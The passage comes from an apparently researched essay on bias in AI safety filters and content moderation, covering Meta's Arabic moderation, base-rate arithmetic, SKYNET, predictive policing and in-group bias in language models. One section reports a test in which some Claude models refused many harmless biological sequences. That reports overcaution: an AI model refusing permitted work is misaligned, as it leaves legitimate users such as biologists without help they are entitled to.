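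None of these experiments included Muslims as a group. The closest evidence is from *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025), which had five open models describe themselves as people from 15 groups. Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters gave less varied self-descriptions than characters of other races or ethnicities, and used more words that set them apart from white characters. The scores were rescaled within each model, so they rank the groups but don't show how large the gaps are. Most Muslims also live outside the Middle East, so Middle Eastern characters are only a rough proxy for them. Names such as "Ms. Garcia" produced less stereotyped text than labels such as "a Hispanic woman", so the labels seem to cause some of the uniformity.

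### Simulated people who agree too much

Researchers who use language models to stand in for survey respondents can measure this loss better, because they can compare the variety in the model's answers with the variety in real people's. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) reports that models gave less diverse answers than humans for every group studied. A model that understates the variety within every group is inaccurate, but its error parallels out-group homogeneity only if it understates some groups' variety more than others'.

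*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measures how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains, which is closer to the stereotype. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% in the models. So about 90% of the real variation is among people with the same politics, compared with 31–40% in the models. For confidence in banks, the share explained by political views rises from about 1.5% among real Americans to as much as 67% in the models. Someone who asked one of these models what a conservative thinks would get a stereotypical answer that doesn't match the views of most conservatives.

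Training data may not be the only cause of this flattening. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compares eleven ready-made models and finds that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes it worse. Developers reward answers that people approve of, and a model may learn to give one acceptable answer where a population would give several. Because this fault comes from how developers shape the model, better data about a minority might not remove it. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) offers a way to check for the fault in individual cases, by counting how many simulated people are closer to their group's typical answers than the real people they represent. Random splits of the human data give a baseline of about 50%, so a much higher rate suggests stereotyping.

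All this concerns what models write, while a filter sorts texts that already exist. A model could write monotonous stories about Muslims and still distinguish a sermon against violence from a call to commit it. A direct test of the third prediction would measure how accurately a filter separates harmful from harmless texts within each group. The best evidence of that kind comes from Arabic.

### One language, many dialects

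In May 2021, evictions of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to protests and then to Hamas rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta, which owns both, commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, after adjusting for the number of users. Meta also left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Because the classifier scanned only Arabic posts, all of its mistakes would have affected Arabic speakers even if it had been perfectly even-handed.

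The consultants also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Fewer people speak it, and the classifiers had learned from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom may not have understood the dialect or its context. If so, the classifiers learned those reviewers' errors. Hebrew reviewers had an easier task, since the language is more standardised and most of its speakers live in one country. But BSR inferred this from interviews, individual cases and internal data, and published no error rate for any dialect. It also had no figures for how much content in either language broke the rules, so it could not say how many removals there should have been.

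Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, have since measured such rates for classifiers of their own. Native speakers wrote harmful and harmless prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and in five dialects. The best classifier started from a model that had learned from about a billion Arabic tweets, and the researchers trained it further on these prompts:

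| Variety of Arabic | Prompts tested | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard | 2,328 | 98% |
| Syrian | 1,030 | 97% |
| Moroccan | 469 | 87% |
| Egyptian | 438 | 99% |
| Palestinian | 348 | 98% |
| Algerian | 193 | 96% |
| All | 4,810 | 97% |

Moroccan prompts made up only a tenth of the test but accounted for about 40% of the mistakes. The published averages imply that the classifier flagged roughly 13% of the harmless Moroccan prompts, compared with under 7% of harmless prompts overall. The filter would work noticeably worse for a Moroccan user, but this would barely affect the overall figure because so many of the prompts are in standard Arabic.

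Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that Moroccan vocabulary differs more from the other varieties and that the training data contained less of it. The harmless Moroccan prompts dealt with self-harm, violence and harassment, as did many of the harmful ones. Standard Arabic and Syrian are the fairer comparison, because their harmless prompts covered those subjects too. The classifier did far better on both, and both had at least twice as many examples, which is consistent with scarcity being part of the problem. There were even fewer Palestinian and Algerian prompts, but the scores for those dialects are weak evidence against this explanation. All their harmless prompts were about adult content and none of the harmful ones were, so the classifier could have got every label right by recognising the subject. For the same reason, the 98% for Palestinian doesn't show that BSR was wrong.

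The classifier is worse at telling harmless from harmful within the Moroccan group, as the third prediction describes, but the cause seems to be unfamiliar language rather than an assumption that Moroccans are alike. An assumption about Arabs or Muslims in general should also have lowered the scores for standard and Syrian Arabic.

The dialect that models handle worst also depends on the task. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether each comment was sexist. On this task, the models did worst on Egyptian, the dialect with the highest accuracy in the safety test.

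Bazaid and Zubiaga compared GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, with smaller models trained on the comments. The overall scores were fairly close, but the smaller models missed subtle sexism, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments that merely dealt with gender, including religious advice about modest dress. When they gave it the definition the native speakers had used, it flagged fewer of these comments, but still too many.

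Some comments that give religious advice on women's clothing demean women and others don't, and the model seems to have trouble telling them apart. This is closer to a fault in how the model represents a group, although it was judging whether the comments were sexist, not whether their writers were dangerous. The right answer is also disputable, since the native speakers often disagreed, and models made more mistakes on the comments that divided them. A two-to-one vote becomes the "correct" label, so disagreement within a group can be lost before the data reaches any model.

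### What Meta changed for Arabic and Hebrew

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out ten and parts of four more, was assessing another six, and declined one, according to Lawfare. Meta (2022) replied that since the crisis it had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. It was still assessing whether it could send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect.

Routing posts by dialect is difficult because systems often misidentify the dialect. In one test in *BARRAC* (2026), a dialect identification system misidentified 8.7% of standard Arabic texts but 62.5% of those in Levantine, the dialect family that includes Palestinian. Levantine texts were only a small part of that test, and on a set with balanced dialects the error rates were mostly between 15% and 33%. Even at those rates, many posts would still reach the wrong reviewer. Knowing the dialect may not help the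 classifier either. Zaghouani and colleagues found that giving it the correct dialect label made almost no difference to how well it told harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Outsiders can't make a table like the one above for Facebook. In 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, asked the company to publish assessments of its classifiers that would allow comparison between languages or regions. Meta replied in *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) that it would keep assessing accuracy but, because of unspecified "limitations", would not collect and share such data.

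### "Shaheed" and the banned list

The Board had made that request in an opinion about the Arabic word "shaheed". The word is usually translated as "martyr", but it has several meanings, and people use it in many languages and communities. Meta keeps a list of dangerous organisations and individuals, and forbids users to praise them, give them substantive support or represent them. It treated "shaheed" as praise whenever the word referred to somebody on the list. When it asked for the Board's opinion, Meta explained that it presumed the word meant "martyr". It did not remove the word when it appeared on its own or referred to anyone else.

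Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta's most-moderated word* quotes the Board's objection that people often use "shaheed" for listed individuals in news reports, academic discussion and debates about human rights. If a man on the list died in an airstrike, a newspaper might quote his family calling him a shaheed, his sister might use the word in mourning, and a supporter might use it to urge others to follow his example. Meta's old rule would have removed all three posts. Satire is also a problem for any rule against praise, because a writer who mocks a militant by pretending to admire him is, read literally, praising him.

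People at Meta, not a model, decided that the difference between those three posts didn't count. A perfect classifier would still have enforced that decision. More training data from Arabic speakers would not have helped, because the labels would have followed the same rule.

Meta had reasons for the rule. The Oversight Board itself accepted that extremists sometimes use "shaheed" to glorify people who died while committing terrorist acts. A blanket presumption is also easier for thousands of reviewers to apply consistently than a judgement about tone. Meta pointed out that, with so many posts, it would be hard to decide whether a post is neutral discussion when it calls a listed man "shaheed" beside a photo of him holding a weapon. But it also conceded that it was probably removing some posts that nobody had meant as support for terrorism.

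In March 2024 the Oversight Board called the ban disproportionate and unnecessary. It recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a signal of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention or call to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. Exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation would still apply. Meta had proposed six signals, but it tested the Board's three on real posts from several markets and found that they caught most of the potentially harmful content. In July 2024 it committed to adopting the recommendation in full, and it has since changed its policy to allow the word in more cases.

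The change has critics on both sides. CyberWell's *Shaheed* argues that the looser rule lets prohibited content stay online. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, found Meta's initial response vague and objected that the company still kept its lists of dangerous organisations and banned phrases secret. One drawback of the Board's rule is that a supporter can now praise a listed man more safely by leaving out weapons and named attacks. The old problem also partly remains, because a family mourning someone who died in a listed attack may have to mention the attack.

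Better wording can't remove every effect of the list. American law forbids giving "material support" to foreign organisations that the government has designated as terrorist, and Meta builds its list partly on those designations. According to BSR, such designations around the world focus disproportionately on people and organisations that identify as Muslim, so Meta's enforcement, whether correct or mistaken, falls more heavily on Arabic speakers. But the law doesn't dictate the whole list, because Meta also includes organisations it has chosen itself, according to EFF, an American digital rights group.

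In Gaza, Hamas was both a listed organisation and the government. BSR noted that the policy had no exception for praising how a listed body governed. Someone who thanked a Hamas-run ministry for mending a water main could therefore break the same rule as someone who cheered a rocket attack, and violations carried especially severe penalties. BSR recommended adjusting the penalty to the organisation and the kind of violation, and considering whether to drop the ban on praise.

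The error that most resembles the stereotype didn't involve a model. During the violence of May 2021, a worker at one of Meta's contractors was copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The worker added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Instagram users searching for it could then no longer find posts about the al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers days earlier. Because of the shared name, posts about a place of worship were treated like posts about an armed group. BSR found no sign of hostility behind the mistake and blamed a lack of oversight. It recommended that Meta's own employees approve every new entry before it takes effect.

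## How rare threats, thresholds and repeated checks turn small errors into mass suspicion

The last two predictions are that, after one member of a group offends, a filter will become more likely to flag people who share only a religion, a name or a place with the offender, and that thousands of harmless messages will then fail to correct this. Both are hard to test without knowing how many innocent people a filter flags when it treats every group alike, a number that is large when offences are rare.

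### Ten offenders in a million

The share of a filter's flags that are correct depends on three numbers. The base rate, π, is how common offenders are among the people screened. The detection rate, d, is the share of offenders the filter flags, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless people it flags:

share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, 10 of whom are planning real harm. Its classifier catches 99% of offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. On average it flags 9.9 offenders and about 1,000 harmless users, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. Catching every offender would hardly change this. To make half the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.001%, or one harmless user in 100,000.

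If a second group of one million users also has 10 offenders but a false positive rate of 0.4%, the classifier flags about 4,000 harmless people in that group, and only about 0.25% of the flags are correct. Someone who saw only the totals, about 1,010 flags in the first group and 4,010 in the second, might conclude that the second group was four times as dangerous.

The formula separates two complaints that people often make together. Even an unbiased filter can flag a thousand innocent people for every ten offenders, because offenders are rare. Only the difference between 0.1% and 0.4% needs an explanation such as a stereotype, a skewed training set or an unfamiliar dialect.

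### Fifty-five million phones

Bias can also enter through the choice of whom to screen. In 2012 analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) described a program called SKYNET, which looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces their slides. The analysts scored about 55 million phone identifiers on 80 features of how people called and travelled, without using the content of their calls.

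The NSA analysts had only seven known couriers to learn from. They left out each one in turn, trained a classifier on the other six and 100,000 random phones, and checked whether it could find the one left out. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the false positive rate was 0.18%. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out that this would mislabel about 99,000 people if applied to all 55 million. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008%, or about 4,400 phones.

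The slides don't give the number of real couriers. If there were 1,000, which is probably an overestimate, the classifier would have found 500 of them. About 0.5% of its flags would have been correct at the higher false positive rate and 10% at the lower one.

The test was weak because it rested on only seven known cases, an objection from the data scientist Patrick Ball reported in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* A threshold that catches half of seven couriers could easily catch anywhere from a fifth to four fifths of others like them. The analysts had also kept only the extra training examples whose travel patterns looked "interesting", so they had partly chosen the patterns the classifier would learn to find.

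The agency had some reason to think the scoring worked. Among the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, while a random choice would have included fewer than one. But this test counts agreement with the agency's existing suspicions as success. The agency may have been wrong about some of those 21 people, or right to ignore the other 479.

One slide identifies Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the highest-scoring person among those who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he has denied. Zaidan often travelled to conflict areas to report, and a journalist who does that may well have travel patterns like a courier's. The classifier had no feature for profession, so it could not distinguish between the two.

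SKYNET is weak evidence that a classifier can learn a stereotype of Muslims. Its features did not include religion, and almost everyone it scored was Muslim because the NSA had chosen to screen Pakistan. A classifier that treated every Pakistani alike would still have wrongly flagged almost only Muslims. It is also unclear what a high score led to. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* reported that outsiders did not know whether people reviewed the results. The slides describe their findings as preliminary, so they don't support the claim that SKYNET chose whom to kill.

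### A thousand messages

A chatbot's filter may check the same person thousands of times. If each check has the same false positive rate f, and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless user gets at least one flag in n messages is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Harmless users who receive | At 0.1% per message | At 0.4% per message |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag in 100 messages | 10% | 33% |
| At least one flag in 1,000 messages | 63% | 98% |
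| Three or more flags in 1,000 messages | 8% | 76% |

After 1,000 messages, most harmless users in both groups have at least one flag. A company might therefore suspend only accounts with three flags. This rule is more lenient for the first group, but it makes the gap between the groups much wider. The filter is four times as likely to flag a message from the second group, but the rule is more than nine times as likely to suspend its members.

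Running several filters at once has a similar effect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can run several classifiers on one conversation, each designed to detect a different kind of harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). If five independent classifiers each wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages, together they would wrongly flag about 0.5%.

In practice, errors aren't independent, because people write about the same things repeatedly. Imagine 1,000 harmless users who send 1,000 messages each, and a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of those messages, or 1,000 in total. If every message has the same independent chance of being flagged, about 630 users get at least one flag. But if one user works on a subject that always triggers the filter, that person could get all 1,000. Assuming independence therefore tends to exaggerate how many users get flagged and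 understate how many flags the worst-affected users get.

Biologists are a likely example. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models screen biological sequences, some toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none. These were the models' own refusals in a test, not flags from a classifier in use. Still, a model that refuses a third of harmless sequences could have a tiny refusal rate across all its users, because so few of them send biological sequences.

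If the word "Muslim" raises a filter's scores, an imam or a student of Islamic history can be flagged repeatedly, just as the biologist can. A reviewer may see forty flags on one account as a pattern of suspicious behaviour, even though the filter has made the same error forty times.

### Why a small difference in scores matters

Operators often choose a threshold by deciding how many false positives to tolerate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes the usual practice as fixing a small false positive rate and then measuring how much harmful content the filter still catches. That rate is normally an average over all traffic, so a group whose harmless messages score slightly higher than other people's will have a higher false positive rate than the average.

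Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve, and one group's curve sits 0.44 standard deviations higher than everyone else's. That is a modest difference, and the two curves mostly overlap:

| Harmless messages flagged, most users | Harmless messages flagged, higher-scoring group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.4% | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 5 |

The ratio grows as the threshold rises, because the filter then flags only the far tail of each curve, where a small shift makes the largest proportional difference. A company that raises its threshold flags fewer innocent people in both groups, but the remaining errors may fall more unevenly between them. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so these ratios are only illustrative. But they show how an association between a group and harm that is too weak to notice in ordinary messages could produce a fourfold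 difference in flags.

### Meta after 7 October

Staff can also make a filter flag more of a group's comments by lowering the threshold for that group, without changing the classifier. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Meta's managers did this after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram, and the managers tightened the automatic filters. According to one manager, comments that broke the rules kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories. Meta responded by tightening the filters again, but only there.

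US Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the Journal's figures in a letter to Meta that December. Meta normally hid a comment when its system was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. It lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. A comment that scored 30% would have been hidden if it came from Ramallah but not if it came from Tel Aviv.

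Meta was hiding comments scored between 25% and 40% only in the Palestinian territories. If the scores were accurate, 60–75% of those comments broke no rule. But they may not have been, since BSR had already concluded that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably worse at Palestinian Arabic than at other dialects.

The Oversight Board's December 2023 decision, *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, confirms part of this account but differs on its scope. Meta told the Board that it had lowered the thresholds for removing hate speech, incitement and harassment in content from Israel and Gaza, in every language. The Board does not mention a lower threshold for Palestinians alone. The Journal described hidden comments and the Board described removed content, so both accounts may be correct. By 11 December, Meta had not restored the old thresholds. The Board accepted that the change reduced the risk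 of missing harmful content, but found that it made mistaken removals more likely.

A reasonable defence of what Meta did is that the same score is stronger evidence of rule-breaking when rule-breaking becomes more common. A comment scored at 25% has odds of 1 to 3 of breaking the rules. If the odds that any comment breaks the rules had risen fivefold since the classifier was calibrated, the true odds for this comment would be 5 to 3, or about 63%. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports a five- to tenfold increase in comments from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories.

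But the defence holds only if a larger share of comments broke the rules, and a rise in the number of comments doesn't establish that. It also assumes that harmless comments looked the same as before the war. People whose relatives are dying write about bombs, killing and martyrs, so their harmless comments probably scored higher too.

This is the closest real counterpart to the fourth prediction, and to some Americans holding "Muslims in general" responsible for the Paris attacks. Palestinians with no connection to Hamas faced a stricter filter than other people because of where they lived. Meta's reasoning was somewhat different, since it was reacting to a surge in comments, and nobody is reported to have held the commenters responsible for the attack. Managers made the decision, and nothing in either account suggests that the classifier itself began to give Palestinians higher scores.

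Some Meta employees objected. Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally around the world, but one employee wrote in an internal forum for Muslim staff that "what we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed".

A separate error that month did come from a model. In some profiles, Instagram's automatic translation rendered the word "Palestinian", an emoji and an Arabic phrase praising God as "Palestinian terrorists". The system had apparently learned to associate Palestinians with terrorism from text, as GPT-3 had with Muslims, and no threshold was involved.

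The stricter enforcement also affected Israelis and their supporters. In the Board's case, a user had posted a video of a woman begging her kidnappers for her life, to show the horror of the attack. Meta's systems removed it because it matched a stored copy of a banned video. Meta at least withheld the usual "strikes" for such matches, so that repeated errors would not lead to suspended accounts.

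Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documents 1,050 cases of what the organisation considers wrongful suppression in October and November, 1,049 of them involving support for Palestine. The cases, mostly in English and from more than 60 countries, were sent in by people responding to a public appeal, so they can't be used to estimate how often the lower thresholds led to mistakes. Meta admitted to Human Rights Watch that its temporary measures might end up "inadvertently limiting harmless or even helpful content". Meta publishes no error rates for its automated systems, so outsiders can't calculate how many harmless comments it hid.

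### What AI companies publish

Anthropic has published some of the figures needed for such a calculation. Its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers, trained on written rules, that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper reports that they increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the true increase was zero.

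*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version flagged 0.05% of real conversations in a test where it could not block any. Some of those conversations may have been real attempts at misuse, so this is a flag rate rather than a false-positive rate. But such attempts are probably rare, so most of the flags are likely to be false.

If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.05% per exchange would still flag 39% of harmless users at least once in 1,000 exchanges, compared with 98% at the older rate. The true shares must be far lower because these classifiers react to areas of science that most people never mention, though a chemistry teacher may be flagged often.

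An earlier version in the same paper used two stages. A classifier that needed little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate one, which made the decision. The first classifier can therefore wrongly flag many messages without refusing anyone. This design could also hide a disparity, because one group's messages might go to the second classifier far more often than other groups' without being refused more often.

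Account bans give another partial view. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and its figures for the previous half-year contain these counts:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

The appeal success rate more than tripled, but it isn't a false positive rate, because about 96% of banned users never appealed. The 42,000 successful appeals in 2026 would cover every error if none of those users had been banned by mistake, but there would have been about 1.2 million errors if they had been banned wrongly as often as those who appealed. The ban total also includes people banned for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, regardless of what they wrote.

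None of these figures is broken down by language, religion or nationality. Academic benchmarks have a similar gap. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured missed harm and false positives for 19 safety filters by subject, such as finance or law, but did not compare groups of users. It found that the filters often erred towards letting harmful content through, which counts against the idea that safety filters are generally too suspicious.

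Companies would find it difficult to break down false flags by religion, because they usually don't know what their users believe and may have good reasons not to ask. A breakdown by language would be easier. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, a company would need about 200,000 harmless messages in a language to expect 100 false flags, which is enough for a rough estimate. A large chatbot company should have that many in Arabic or Urdu.

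### When flags become training data

The fifth prediction is that harmless cases fail to correct a filter. This can happen when a company checks some people more than others, then retrains the filter on the offences it finds.

If two groups of 100,000 users each include 1,000 offenders, and a company checks 5% of the first group and 20% of the second, reviewers who make no mistakes will find about 50 offenders in the first group and 200 in the second. If the company then retrains its filter on these results and treats everyone it didn't catch as harmless, the filter will rate the second group as four times as likely to offend. When the company uses the new scores to decide whom to check, it again checks the second group four times as often.

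Reviewers found nothing wrong in 99% of the accounts they checked in each group. If the company kept those results and compared offences with the number of checks, the difference between the groups would disappear. The extra checks could even help the second group by giving the filter more examples of that group's harmless messages to learn from. So the fifth prediction holds if the company discards the results of checks that found nothing wrong, but may well fail if it keeps them.

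*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and colleagues, 2017) examines the same problem and proves why software can keep sending police to one neighbourhood whatever its true crime rate. The model works like an urn with balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. The colour drawn decides where the police go. If they find a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, making that neighbourhood more likely to be drawn again.

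When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn's starting balls and the luck of the early draws decide which looks worse, and later draws don't reliably correct it. If one has a rate of 10% and the other 11%, nearly all patrols eventually go to the second, though this can take a very long time. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the second neighbourhood would have about four million recorded crimes on average by the time the first had a million. Software that sends every patrol to whichever area has the longer record concentrates patrols in one area much faster. Residents' reports weaken this feedback loop because they can add to a neighbourhood's record without a patrol, but they don't end it.

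In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California, through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that forecast where crimes would occur. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although a national health survey suggested that people used drugs at similar rates across the city. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, but it would still have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, because place acted as a proxy for race.

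Lum and Isaac then simulated the feedback by adding 20% to the crimes found wherever the algorithm sent police. The algorithm assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being concentrated in those places. The 20% was their assumption, so the simulation shows how such a feedback loop would work but can't show how strong it is in a real city. Lum told Science News in *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* that nothing was wrong with the algorithm, which had learned the patterns in its data.

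In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol made the good point that it did not forecast drug crimes, because police may enforce drug laws selectively. Its founders later studied Los Angeles and found that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether software or human analysts chose the locations, according to The Markup (2021). This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, who may have been biased in the same way.

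A filter in this kind of loop learns nothing from harmless behaviour, but only because it never receives the results of checks that found nothing wrong. The man who explained away his Muslim neighbour's kindness also learned nothing from it, though he had seen it. Whether companies' misuse classifiers have such loops depends on which results the companies keep, and the published error rates don't show that.

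### When suspicion is the policy

This arithmetic assumes the operator wants to leave harmless people alone. In Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor the population and pick out people for investigation. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app officials used with it. The app directed officials to investigate 36 types of people. The behaviour it marked as suspicious included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and collecting money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Authorities sent some of the people the system flagged to political education camps.

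The result looks like the stereotype in its most extreme form, with ordinary Muslim life treated as a sign of danger. It happened because officials had decided what the software should look for, not because the software had misgeneralised from skewed examples. Under this policy, a man who raised money for his mosque counted as a correct detection, and a more accurate system would have found more people like him.

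## Whether a model can hold an attitude, and what changes if it does not

An attitude here means a lasting evaluation of a group, which in people is tied to feeling, belief and motive. In Xinjiang, officials decided which people were suspicious, and their software could find those people without having an attitude towards Muslims. Most companies want their filters to leave harmless Muslims alone, so when a filter flags them anyway, it is less clear whether anyone, or anything, holds an attitude towards them.

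### What prejudice needs in a person

Psychologists' explanations of prejudice rely on group membership, fear and the motive to justify an advantage, all of which a classifier lacks. Belonging to a group affects what people learn about other groups. Schaller and Maass's participants, for example, were less likely to form a false impression that made their own group look bad. People can also feel afraid, because others can hurt them. Someone whose group is better off has a motive to believe that poorer groups deserve their position.

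People's beliefs also sometimes respond to reasons. If someone asks a man why he thinks Muslims are dangerous and he has no good answer, he may change his mind or feel embarrassed. Arguing with a classifier doesn't change what it flags unless somebody retrains it.

But human prejudice doesn't always fit this description. In the shooting game, the happy students, but not the angry ones, shot selectively at people in headgear. Johnson (2019), in *The Psychology of Bias*, points out that implicit biases, which can differ from people's stated beliefs, sometimes respond rationally to evidence and sometimes don't.

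In 1995, the psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji defined implicit attitudes as traces of past experience that people can't accurately identify by introspection and that influence "feeling, thought, or action toward social objects" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*). A classifier comes close to meeting this definition, because the word "or" means that influencing action is enough. Its weights are traces of past examples, and they affect how a company treats people. But Greenwald and Banaji were writing about beings that can introspect, so it would be a stretch to use their definition as proof that software has attitudes.

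### "Prejudice" as a metaphor

On the most sceptical view, a classifier contains only statistics, and calling it prejudiced is a metaphor. This seems right for a filter that counts words. Its weight for "Muslim" is a ratio of two frequencies, and saying that the filter dislikes Muslims does not help explain what it does.

Language models are a harder case, because they reproduce a pattern that psychologists explain by group membership. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models each write 2,000 sentences, half beginning "We are" and half "They are". A separate program labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that received only those opening words, 52 wrote positive sentences more often after "We are", and 50 wrote negative ones more often after "They are".

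Hu and colleagues ran the same analysis on text by people, on real conversations with chatbots, and on 12 models before and after extra training on posts by American Republicans and Democrats:

| Who wrote the sentences | Increase in the odds of a positive sentence after "We are" | Increase in the odds of a negative sentence after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| Models given only the opening words | 93% | 115% |
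| People, in web text used to train models | 68% | 70% |
| Chatbots, in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
| Users, in the same conversations | 86% | 158% |
| 12 models before partisan training | 86% | 83% |
| The same models after it | 361% | 550% |

These are changes in odds, so they look larger than the changes in probability. If 40% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, a 93% increase in the odds would mean that about 56% of its "We are" sentences were positive.

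Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced part of the pattern. Hu and colleagues found that tuned models were less negative about "they" than untuned models from the same families, but not significantly less positive about "we". Models trained further on people's preferences between answers scored lower on both measures, but they also received a different prompt, which included a random sentence from the web. Changing the prompt alone had mixed effects on the few models that could handle both versions, and one of them became more biased on both measures. It is therefore uncertain how much preference training reduced the bias.

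Chinese models show the pattern too. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) reports that instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in positivity between "we" and "they" sentences, but differences in toxicity were more persistent. Several models also wrote more toxic text after the Chinese word for "they" that refers only to women than after the default word, so the contrast between "we" and "they" can also include gender bias.

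A model could learn this without belonging to a group. When people write "we", they usually mean their own group and tend to describe it kindly, so a program that predicts the next word will do the same. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the study, gives this explanation. Some of the effect may also come from the kind of text in which "we are" appears. One of the models wrote "We are a group of talented young people", which could have come from a company's website. Hu and colleagues got similar results when they controlled for topic, which counts somewhat against this second explanation.

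The partisan training supports the statistical view more directly. The smallest GPT-2 model wrote that "they" were "the evil Democrats who have failed America" after training on Republican posts, and "just as despicable as Trump supporters" after training on Democratic posts. When the researchers repeated the training without the positive sentences about "we" and the negative ones about "they", the bias for "we" and the bias against "they" both fell to about the original model's level or below it.

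These results don't refute the sceptical view, but they make it less of a reason to dismiss the problem. The statistics a model learns can include a general way of talking about outsiders, which the model can apply to whichever group is treated as "them" in its training data.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, looked for the source of this pattern inside four older models. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to positive or negative words after prompts about "us" and "them", and found that further training could change the most important connections almost completely. In Llama-3 8B, almost none of the top 300 connections for "us" prompts remained there after training designed to reduce the bias. In Llama-2 7B, even training on the works of Shakespeare replaced 98% of them. Disrupting the top 1% of connections in Llama-3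 lowered its bias score by 36%, compared with 10% for randomly chosen connections, but it also damaged the model's general language ability.

A model might have a distinct attitude to outsiders even if researchers can't find it in a stable place and remove it cleanly, because people's attitudes probably don't sit in one removable part of the brain either. Some of the connections that Prama and colleagues traced may also have more to do with pleasant and unpleasant words in general than with groups. They chose the connections by looking at the next word, and on that measure all four models were slightly more positive about "them" than about "us" (0.267 against 0.233 for Llama-3). The expected bias appeared only in longer passages.

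### Identities assigned by a prompt

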